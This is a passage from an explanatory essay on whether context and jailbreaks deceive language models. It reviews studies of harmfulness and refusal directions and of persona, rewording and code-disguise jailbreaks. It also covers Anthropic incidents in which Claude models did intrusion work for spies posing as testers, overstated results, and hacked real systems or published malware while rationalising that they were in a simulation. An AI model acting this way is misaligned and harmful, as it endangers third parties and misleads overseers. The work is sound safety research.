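Larger commercial models also change their answers as text accumulates, though outside researchers can't usually see their activations. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a belief by what a model says or does. They asked each model a question before and after giving it something to discuss or read. They also had it choose actions that implied an opinion, just as picking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

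In one part of the study, two models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and whether to comply with unsafe requests. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, and in 72.7 percent when the other model tried to persuade it with information. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 24.9 and 27.2 percent. In another part, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures and then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers. When models looked for material themselves, the changes were smaller, between 1.7 and 10.8 percent.

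After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions in 40.0 percent of cases but its stated positions in only 24.9 percent. This mismatch poses the same problem for defining belief by behaviour as the guard in the play did. Geng and colleagues note that a model's outputs may not match its internal beliefs, and they leave the study of its representations to later work. Their topics are also moral and political, so a model that changes its answer on gun control hasn't necessarily come to accept anything false.

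They then tested whether the models were responding to particular arguments by masking the sentences in the reading closest in meaning to the survey question, and found no consistent effect. As they increased the number of masked sentences from 10 to 200, DeepSeek-V3.1's changes fell from 16.6 to 6.7 percent after conservative texts but rose from 10.0 to 27.8 percent after progressive ones. They conclude that the overall framing of the reading affected the models more than any specific information in it, though they concede that their measure of relevance captures similarity of meaning and may miss other kinds.

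*Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) provides a clearer case, because its questions have true and false answers. The researchers tested five models on nine groups of claims about wind energy after exposing them to text about other subjects. The text neither contained the false claims nor gave any evidence for them. All five accepted more false claims than before. Acceptance of false claims rose by 14.22 percentage points more than acceptance of the matching true ones, so the models weren't just becoming more agreeable.

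If a model comes to accept a falsehood this way, nobody has deceived it under the traditional definition, because nobody conveyed the falsehood. The model is more like a guard who drank drugged coffee than one who heard a lie.

### Context as evidence about the speaker

A theory from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, may explain why text that states no falsehood can have such effects. They propose that a model treats its context as evidence about hidden concepts, such as what kind of character is answering. The output then depends on how strongly the context supports each concept $c$:

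$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc .$$

To test this, they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a character answering yes or no when asked whether it would say a certain statement. The characters included a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They also steered the model towards or away from the character. Their formula for the log odds that the model answers in character is

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m .$$

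Here $b$ reflects how likely the character is before any examples, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of the steering. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to the model's behaviour. Because $\alpha$ is greater than zero, each example has less effect than the one before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the probability of an answer in character is about 2 percent with no examples, 12 percent after 4, 50 percent after 16 and 88 percent after 36. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model reaches 50 percent after only 4 examples. A small addition to the context can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot when the model is near the crossover point.

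The formula predicted the model's average behaviour on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. It also worked when Bigelow and colleagues swapped the labels in a sentiment task, much as Halawi and colleagues had done. Bigelow's team tested only one method of steering and only concepts with two alternatives, mainly on a small model. Steering had no clear effect in some other models. A close fit to behaviour also doesn't establish that the model carries out this calculation internally.

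Bigelow and colleagues call $p(c \mid x)$ a belief, but it is a belief about the text. After 36 narcissistic answers, a model that predicts another one hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, the forged timetable is good evidence that the next sentence will mention 23:40, even though it is misleading about when the train leaves. Only an error about the train would mean the model had been deceived, and we can't determine whether it made that error from a theory of how context selects a speaker.

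### The same text as an example or a document

If the context works partly by indicating what kind of speaker comes next, the way it presents a false statement should matter as well as the statement itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* with sets of eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. They presented the same words either as an assistant's earlier replies to users or as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, many of them unrelated to money or sport.

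When the advice appeared as earlier replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or otherwise objectionable ones, to 30.6 percent of the questions in the financial version and 32.3 percent in the sports version. When the advice appeared as documents, the figures were 0.6 and 0.8 percent. There was a gap in all ten sets of advice on each subject, and human raters who didn't know which version they were judging found a similar one. One question was about loneliness after moving abroad. The model recommended cutting off friends and family at home when the advice appeared as earlier replies, and suggested learning a few phrases of the language when it appeared as documents.

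Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with false but harmless claims. The gap was 16.4 points, and the document version again produced almost no misaligned answers. Both versions contained the same falsehoods, so falsity alone can't explain the difference. Content still mattered. When the researchers explicitly asked Gemini to follow the pattern of the financial documents, misaligned answers rose from zero to 54.3 percent on a stricter set of questions. They stayed at zero when the documents contained sound advice of the same length.

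The effect also depends on the model. Grok 4.1 had gaps of about 11 to 13 points, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had none in a smaller test. In gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, the researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished harmful text the model was meant to follow from the other conditions. But steering along it didn't change behaviour reliably, so they don't claim that it causes the effect.

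The experiment measures whether answers are misaligned, and a model could have believed the claims in the documents without becoming reckless on other subjects. In a further test, closer to the timetable case, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini questions about money and sport along with a mixture of sound and harmful documents. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, only 1.0 percent of its financial answers and 2.6 percent of its sports answers were unsafe. Gemini had learned enough about money and sport in training to discount bad advice. It may know nothing about tonight's last train, in which case a forged page could be its only evidence.

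## When a jailbreak succeeds, has the model misjudged the request?

A jailbreak might make a harmful request seem harmless, as the false inspector convinced the guard that she was there on business. Or it might leave the model's assessment of the request alone and stop the model from refusing, like the drug in the guard's coffee. Both would produce the same output, but several groups of researchers have looked for separate signs of harmfulness and refusal in models' activations. The sign of harmfulness should fall if the jailbreak deceives the model about how harmful the request is, and remain if it only blocks refusal.

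In the nurse example, Bob's false claim changed the chatbot's estimate of who the user was, but Carol's string didn't. Here the estimate is of how harmful the request is.

If the model registers less harm after a jailbreak, that wouldn't prove it was deceived. Someone might have reworded the request so that an answer really would do less harm, and the model would then be right. If the model registers as much harm as before, the jailbreak might still have misled it about something else, such as who is asking.

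### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the assistant-trained versions of three open models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. A chatbot's software surrounds the user's message with formatting tokens, which mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's message and at the last formatting token before the reply. Attention can bring information about the whole request to either position, but the researchers suspected that models settle on refusing only at the formatting tokens.

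At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and did the same for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests by comparing their activations $h$ with the two averages:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}) .$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a request has a similarity of 0.7 with the harmful average and 0.6 with the harmless one, $s$ is 0.1, and the request falls on the harmful side.

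We can't separate harmfulness from refusal using these averages, because the model refused all the requests in one and answered all those in the other. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. Llama 3, for example, refused a question about how to "strangle" options, which is an investment strategy.

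At the end of the user's message, the harmful requests were mostly on the harmful side even when the model answered them, and the harmless ones were mostly on the harmless side even when it refused. At the last formatting token, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. The activations therefore seem to reflect mainly harmfulness at the first position and mainly refusal at the second. Zhao and colleagues average $s$ over all layers at each position and call the results the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal.

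### An experiment in which "No" means harmless

To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at the end of the user's message. They computed a refusal direction from refused and answered requests at the last formatting token. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

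Steering along either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. At the most effective layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94 percent of the time and the refusal direction 100 percent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both could produce refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects.

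Researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A harmless request about turning off the lights should get the answer "No", which also resembles a refusal. Steering should change that answer to "Certainly" if it makes the model treat the request as harmful, but leave it as "No" if it only makes refusal-like words more probable.

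| Request | Steering | Answer to the question about harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Towards harmfulness | Often changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Away from harmfulness | Often changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The results for the harmfulness direction are good evidence that steering along it does more than push the model towards refusing, because such a push would have produced more "No" answers to harmless requests, and the steering produced fewer. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Steering towards refusal might make the model treat a request as more harmful and also make the word "No" more probable, and the two effects could cancel out. The researchers also steered along the harmfulness direction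 only at tokens before the question, but along the refusal direction at all input tokens, because the refusal direction had almost no effect otherwise.

### Jailbreaks that leave harmfulness in place

Zhao and colleagues then measured three kinds of jailbreak: character strings meaningless to human readers, persuasive rewordings, and ready-made framings such as personas. Some persuasive rewordings made harmful requests register with the model as harmless. The other two kinds generally suppressed refusal, often while the request still registered as harmful.

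The researchers also built a detector that flags a request when its harmfulness score is positive, which gives a rough idea of how often this happened. The table shows the percentage of successful jailbreak prompts that the detector still flagged.

| Kind of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meaningless strings | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Persuasive rewordings | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
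| Ready-made framings | 100 | 100 | 53.5 |

Some real jailbreaks thus work like Carol's string, changing the answer while the request still registers as harmful. The persuasive rewordings are better candidates for deception, particularly when they give a false purpose. But even among those that succeeded, most still registered as harmful in two of the three models. And nearly half of the successful framings registered as harmless in Qwen2, so the kind of jailbreak isn't enough to tell whether the model misjudged the request.

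Changing a model's weights can also separate compliance from harmfulness. After the researchers trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed.

### Three attacks on Llama

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, used the same two positions to study later models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared prompts that give the model a persona, prompts that reword the request, and prompts that disguise it as computer code. In Llama, the three kinds of successful jailbreak left different patterns:

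| Prompt | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Harmfulness during the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | High | High | – |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording | Low | High | High |
| Disguise as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Before the model answers, the persona's effect resembles that of the drug in the coffee. The rewording fits deception better, because the model seems ready to refuse but doesn't register the harm. Oddly, the model still complies when the refusal reading is high, which suggests that activity along that direction isn't enough to produce a refusal. The patterns were less clear in Qwen, where both the persona and the rewording left moderate to high readings for harmfulness and refusal.

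For the last column, Chua and colleagues made a new measurement. They found a harmfulness direction for the answer itself by averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In the answers that the persona and the rewording elicited, the harmfulness and refusal signals were both about as strong as in other harmful answers. The researchers conclude that the model recognises what it is writing, but too late to change course.

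If that is right, the rewording may mislead the model only until it starts answering. Suppose the guard lets the false inspector in and then watches her load the warehouse's televisions into a van. Her story no longer explains his behavior if he keeps holding the gate open for her.

But "recognises" may be too strong. A harmful answer contains different words from an answer about Roman history, so the model's activations would differ even if the model made no assessment of harm. For each kind of attack, Chua and colleagues also took the reading at the point in the answer where the signal was strongest. These readings show that information about harmful content is present somewhere in the answer, but not that the model has noticed a mistake.

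### Connecting harmfulness to refusal

If a model registers harm but doesn't refuse, a developer can try to make the first lead to the second. Chua and colleagues do this by training the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions, each at its own position. For a harmful request, training reduces

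$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target of 0.5. Suppose a persona gives readings of 0.6 for harmfulness and −0.1 for refusal. The first term is zero and the second is 0.6, so training raises the refusal reading. For harmless requests, training penalises positive readings on either direction. The researchers add a similar penalty during the answer, a term that keeps the model's responses to harmless requests close to what they were, and ordinary training on examples of refusal.

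The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 43.0 to 9.2 percent for Llama and from 63.2 to 13.3 percent for Qwen. The models' scores on general tests hardly changed. On one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 10.9 to 3.5 percent for Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 percent for Qwen. Refusal examples alone, without the new terms, left average success rates of 15.7 percent for Llama and 25.7 percent for Qwen and made both models refuse many more harmless requests.

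The defence was least effective against requests disguised as code, whose success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 percent for Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 percent for Qwen. This fits the account, because the defence strengthens an existing sign of harmfulness, and requests disguised as code barely produce one before the model answers. Chua and colleagues call a model "genuinely deceived" when it treats both the request and its own answer as benign, and they leave this as an open problem. A developer would then have to improve the model's recognition of harm as well as its response to it.

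The overall fall in success rates is weaker evidence that recognition during the answer matters. Versions of the training that acted only before the answer or only during it resisted attacks about as well on average, and combining them mainly reduced refusals of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about the defence, and anyone who can retrain the model can undo it with about 160 harmful examples.

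### Where role play has its effect

A role play can combine a persona with a scenario and instructions about how to answer. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four role plays on models with 7 to 14 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Depending on the model and the set of requests, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of harmful requests without a role play and 0 to 10.4 percent with one, averaged over the four role plays. The parts of a role play often had larger effects together than alone.

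The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form. They subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones, once for the plain requests and once within the role play. If $r$ is the plain difference and $\delta$ is the difference within the role play, the fraction of the original difference that survives is

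$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2} .$$

For example, if $r$ is (2, 0) and $\delta$ is (1.5, 1), then $\rho$ is 0.75. The second component of $\delta$ doesn't affect $\rho$ because it is perpendicular to the original difference.

In the late layers of three of the models, when the role play turned a refusal into an answer, $\rho$ was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request but only between 0.09 and 0.14 at the formatting tokens where the answer begins. When the model still refused, $\rho$ at those tokens was between 0.26 and 0.30. So harmful and harmless requests remain distinguishable at the request, but the difference has less influence where the model starts to answer.

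This looks more like the actor playing a guard, who can open the gate to a character he knows is a burglar, than the guard who believed the inspector. But the harmful and harmless versions of the request contain different words, so some of the difference at the request would remain however the model interpreted it. The formatting tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference there must come from earlier in the text. A fair comparison would need two positions that receive the same context, which the request and the formatting tokens do not.

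To test for a causal effect, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference back to the activations at the start of the answer. In selected settings, the models then refused every harmful request they had answered within the role play. Those tests used the same requests to compute the change and to measure its effect, but the researchers also tested new requests. In Llama, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with what those heads produced without the scenario. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, and replacing random heads did not have the same effect.

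Intervening on the activations at the start of the answer can therefore restore refusal, but it doesn't necessarily restore good judgement. Steering against the effects of the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries information from the request to the refusal. In most of their models, adding the role play also meant removing a short standard instruction to be helpful. But Gemma never had this instruction and gave similar results, with $\rho$ of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

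### Does measurement position explain the disagreement?

In the earlier *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models and concluded instead that effective ones noticeably reduce a model's perception of harmfulness. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite harmful questions as harmless ones with most of the same words, and compared the activations for each pair. Successful jailbreaks lowered activation along this direction in most of the models, though much less in MPT 7B.

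Ball and colleagues measured activations at the formatting tag that marks the end of the user's message. According to Zhao and colleagues, activations there mainly reflect refusal. If so, the result is almost guaranteed, because a successful jailbreak has by definition stopped the model from refusing. Anyone who measured only at the later position would think the persona in Chua and colleagues' study lowered harmfulness.

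But position probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues knew of research linking that tag to refusal, so they derived a second direction from activations averaged over all the tokens of the question. The pattern was similar, though weaker in every model except MPT 7B. The later studies also found lower harmfulness readings at the end of the user's message for some rewordings and for requests disguised as code. So the disagreement may come partly from the kinds of jailbreak each study tested and partly from the models. None of these studies measured all 25 kinds at both positions, which would be the most direct check.

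In a plain request, the user's message ends where the request ends, but some jailbreaks add text after the request. A reading at the end of the message then includes the effects of that text, while a reading at the request doesn't.

Ball and colleagues also found that how much a jailbreak lowered perceived harmfulness didn't clearly match how often it succeeded. One kind worked on 97 percent of the requests to Qwen 1.5 14B while lowering perceived harmfulness relatively little, and the kinds that lowered it most weren't the most successful. They therefore suggested that reducing perceived harmfulness may be only one of several ways jailbreaks work. They also showed only that perceived harmfulness fell when jailbreaks succeeded, not that the fall caused the success.

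### One mechanism or many?

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, we might be able to learn from a single experiment whether they deceive models. Some of Ball and colleagues' results suggest that different kinds of jailbreak do work in similar ways. The researchers computed a vector for each kind from the difference it made to the model's activations, then subtracted that vector while the model was processing other kinds. Among jailbreaks that had succeeded before, the average success rate fell below 14 percent for every vector in their main comparison, and often to nearly zero. When they subtracted random vectors of the same size, it fell only to between 57 and 71 percent.

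Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found more variety among jailbreaks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods, and trained probes on five open models to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three of the models and at least 70 percent for the other two (guessing would give 50 percent). But when the researchers left one attack method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically under 70 percent and often worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral, which hadn't had explicit safety training, did consistently better.

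Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of prompts, and that a single straight direction in the activations doesn't capture these features well. By altering activations to follow the predictions of a simple non-linear probe, they could raise the average rate of compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0 to 41.0 percent or lower it to 4.8 percent. Linear probes had smaller effects. They say universal features might still exist that their probes couldn't find.

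The two sets of results are compatible if jailbreaks have different causes but share the same last step. A padlock on the warehouse gate would keep out the false inspector, the woman with the drug and the doctor, even if the guard would have opened it to each of them for a different reason. Similarly, a vector that restores refusal may stop many kinds of jailbreak, but we can't infer from this whether each one lowered the model's estimate of harm. We can't infer it from Kirch and colleagues' probes either, because they predict whether a jailbreak succeeds, not harmfulness.

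### Is the harmfulness direction a judgement?

All these arguments assume that the direction called "harmfulness" measures something like a judgement that a request is harmful. It might instead track violent words, or topics that are common in collections of harmful requests. Harmless questions like the one about strangling options register as harmless despite the violent word, which suggests that the direction doesn't just track such words. The reply-inversion experiment is stronger evidence for the assumption, because steering along the direction changes the model's answers to questions explicitly about harm.

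Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief-like representation include use and accuracy. The steering results suggest that the models use the representation, though steering didn't always produce refusals. The evidence for accuracy is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' detector did well on requests like those used to build it, but on a set of real conversations it flagged only 34.0 percent of the unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7 percent with Llama 3. A low reading on an unfamiliar kind of prompt could therefore reflect a measurement error rather than a misjudgement by the model.

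The model may also have several representations of harm, and a jailbreak could suppress one without affecting the others. The researchers found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. They tried to make Qwen2 treat requests involving hate, harassment and violence as harmless by steering against a harmfulness direction. With the direction for that category, the model answered "No" to the question about harm every time. It did so 52 percent of the time with the average of the directions for all categories, and only 32 percent of the time with the direction for political campaigning.

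The meaning of a direction can also change with the context, as Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality. A jailbreak could therefore lower a harmfulness reading by changing how the model represents harm, without making the request seem harmless. Chowdhury and colleagues checked for this and found that, at the start of the answer, the difference between harmful and harmless requests had both shrunk and changed direction. The change in direction alone therefore doesn't explain their result, but it may contribute to others.

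Even an accurate and stable direction might not represent the judgement that matters here. "This is a dangerous kind of question" is a judgement about a text, while "answering this would do harm" also depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A pharmacist can see that a question about lethal doses is dangerous and still answer it because she believes the caller is a doctor. If the caller is lying, he has deceived her without changing her view of what kind of question it is. A jailbreak could work on a model in the same way while leaving the harmfulness reading high, and these experiments wouldn't detect it.

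### Larger models

Most of these experiments used models with between 3 and 14 billion weights, and Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not generalise to larger ones. Some of the structure seems to carry over to other models. Chua and colleagues found similar relationships between the harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models, although the separation before the answer was less clean in Qwen and Mistral. They also applied their defence to models with 70 and 72 billion weights. In the 70-billion-weight Llama, the layers with the clearest separation were at about the same relative depth as in the smaller version.

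Before the defence, disguising requests as code succeeded 68.8 percent of the time in the larger Llama and 35.0 percent in the smaller one. The researchers suggest that larger models comply more often because they understand adversarial prompts better. A model that understands a disguised request better might also be more likely to recognise that it is harmful. If so, the cases that look most like deception in a small model could become cases where a larger model recognises the harm but does not refuse. The defence reduced the success rate to 24.2 percent.

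Besides being larger, many frontier systems, the most capable models at any given time, write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A sign of harmfulness that appears only during writing could then affect the final reply, but that wouldn't guarantee a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier research on role play in which models complied even when they acknowledged the risks in their written reasoning. Written reasoning is also part of the output, so it can't replace measuring the activations, which the companies that develop these systems can do.

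## What if a model is misled about who is asking or where it is?

A model can recognize that a request is dangerous and still be wrong about who sent it, or about whether the computers it is working on are real. A context that contains a definite false claim about either is the strongest candidate for deception, because there is a plain fact for the model to get wrong. Bob's claim to be a nurse was a hypothetical example, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has disclosed two real cases.

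### Spies who said they were security testers

In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people made the decisions at a few key points.

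Claude's safety training should have led it to refuse. Anthropic writes that the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and "convinced Claude that it was being used in defensive cybersecurity testing". Companies pay people to attack their systems, so the same technical request can be honest work or a crime depending on who makes it. Anthropic calls the method role-play and "social engineering", the security industry's term for manipulating people. The law firm Paul, Weiss uses the word "tricked" in its summary.

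The operators were role-playing and, according to Anthropic, Claude didn't know it. Shanahan and colleagues use "role-play" in a different sense. This case is more like the woman telling the warehouse guard she was a fire inspector than the play at the gate.

The operators clearly met two of the four conditions for deception by deliberately conveying a falsehood about who they were. The other two conditions are that Claude took the falsehood as true and that it did so because of what they told it. Anthropic asserts both when it writes "convinced", but it doesn't quote Claude's reasoning or describe any test of what Claude would have done without the claim.

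Such a test, running the same tasks with and without the false claim, would show whether the claim mattered. It may not have, because the operators also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and kept the larger purpose out of the context. If Claude would have done those tasks for anybody, the claim made no difference, and Claude was ignorant of the attack rather than wrong about it, like the newspaper reader who never learns of the earthquake. Or the claim may have worked as Bob's did, by making an honest purpose more probable without making it more likely than not. We would need other evidence to tell whether Claude believed the purpose was honest or only considered it more probable.

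Claude also gave the operators false information. It overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this hallucination and uses the language of manipulation only for the operators, who had a purpose.

### A simulation with a live internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed the other case. Anthropic had been testing models on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, and neither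 company knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It later found a fourth, from January.

The prompt here described a real scene to the models as fake, whereas people who test models usually worry that the model will detect that a realistic scene is fake.

The traditional definition of deception requires an intention to deceive. Anthropic believed what it told the models, so under this definition it made an error and didn't deceive anyone, although some philosophers would call this inadvertent deception, as with Steffi's talk on Lewis. It wasn't deception under Searcy and Nowicki's definition either, because the false statement didn't benefit Anthropic, just as a mistaken alarm call doesn't benefit the caller.

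Whether the models took the falsehood as true is a separate question. This time, Anthropic published some of what the models wrote while working.

| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They were real, but part of the exercise | Carried on in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | They might be real, and then that they were simulated | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems |
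| An internal research model | They were part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company | Stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Carried on after trying to abandon the task |

Mythos 5 came close to the truth early on, when it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the calendar showed 2026, which was the correct year.

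In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted under a "false belief" and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the models' own conduct).

### Anthropic changes its mind about belief

On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The blogger thezvi had already doubted the July account, writing in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the models had probably rationalised. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had also listed "motivated reasoning" among the causes.

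For the September analysis, Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies called 79 percent of the pieces real. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence as real in only 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

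This comparison is somewhat unfair to the original model. The copies had a direct question to answer, and they saw each piece without the context in which Anthropic had said that everything was simulated. Someone who trusts that statement should discount signs of reality, since a good simulation would contain them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt leaves a 1 percent probability that the internet is real, and that each sign is four times as likely if it is. After $n$ independent signs, the odds are

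$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 4^n .$$

One sign raises the probability that the environment is real to only about 4 percent, so it is reasonable to call that sign part of the simulation, but five signs raise the probability to about 91 percent. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. The signs weren't independent, because a simulation that fakes one website well will probably fake the next one too, but it is hard to believe that trust in the prompt justified dismissing nearly all of them.

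The timing also suggests that the prompt isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic stopped at many points in the record and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the software, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that they might. Much later, when it published the software, the figure was near zero. If the model's belief that its actions wouldn't affect real systems had rested on the prompt, it should have weakened as contrary evidence came in. Instead, the belief strengthened after the model had chosen a plan, which in a person would look like self-deception.

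### Did the stated belief guide the action?

Anthropic tested this by returning to a point in the record, changing the text, and running the model again from there. After it added more signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the share in which the model acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent.

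Stating bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet did stop Mythos 5 from publishing the software by the original route in every run, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Perhaps the model needed stronger evidence than "might be real" before it would hold back. But a joint review by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, is less reassuring. In an AISI test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports AISI's finding that the model carried on even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm. If the model carries on after being told the truth, a false belief can't fully explain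 its behaviour.

The other models differ from Mythos 5, and from each other. When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7, it said 89 percent of the time that its target was a real company, and 75 percent of the time that it was authorised to be there. Further evidence that the company was real had no effect on its behaviour. However, a banner forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Its important mistake was therefore about permission. Nobody had told it that it could attack this company. The prompt didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, and Opus 4.7 assumed this company was included because it could reach the company and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. The one falsehood Anthropic did convey was that there was no internet access, and Opus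 4.7 had plainly stopped accepting it. So even if Anthropic had been lying, Opus 4.7 would not have been deceived about internet access.

The internal research model is the best candidate for having a false belief that guided its actions. It spent about 50,000 tokens examining whether its internet was real. When rerun from the point where it had originally stopped, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5 percent of the time, so its good behaviour in July's account was partly luck. It backed off every time when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real, and never when the sentence said that the situation was simulated. Such a sentence can therefore control what the model does, but inserting it is a further change to the context, so the result doesn't show that the model's own sentences controlled its actions in the original run.

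Readings from inside Mythos 5 are weaker evidence. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's activations into descriptions in ordinary English. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had a description suggesting that the environment was real. The descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive. Anthropic also ran all of these experiments on its own models, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to investigate the incidents separately.

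### When a model suspects a test

METR (2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system detecting that it is in an evaluation. Anthropic called the rate of such awareness "significant, and not always verbalized" in its safety assessment of Mythos 5.

In the July incidents, the models correctly believed they were in an evaluation, because Anthropic had told them so, but they misjudged how far it extended. Similarly, an actor who knows he is in a play might mistake a real policeman who walks on stage for a member of the cast.

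In September, Anthropic reported an experiment on how models act when they think a setting is fake. The researchers built capture-the-flag exercises that could only be solved by breaking the rules, set on an imitation internet with an automated system simulating the surroundings. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of the harmful runs, the model treated something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 percent it accepted that the computers were real but took everyone it met for bots or actors.

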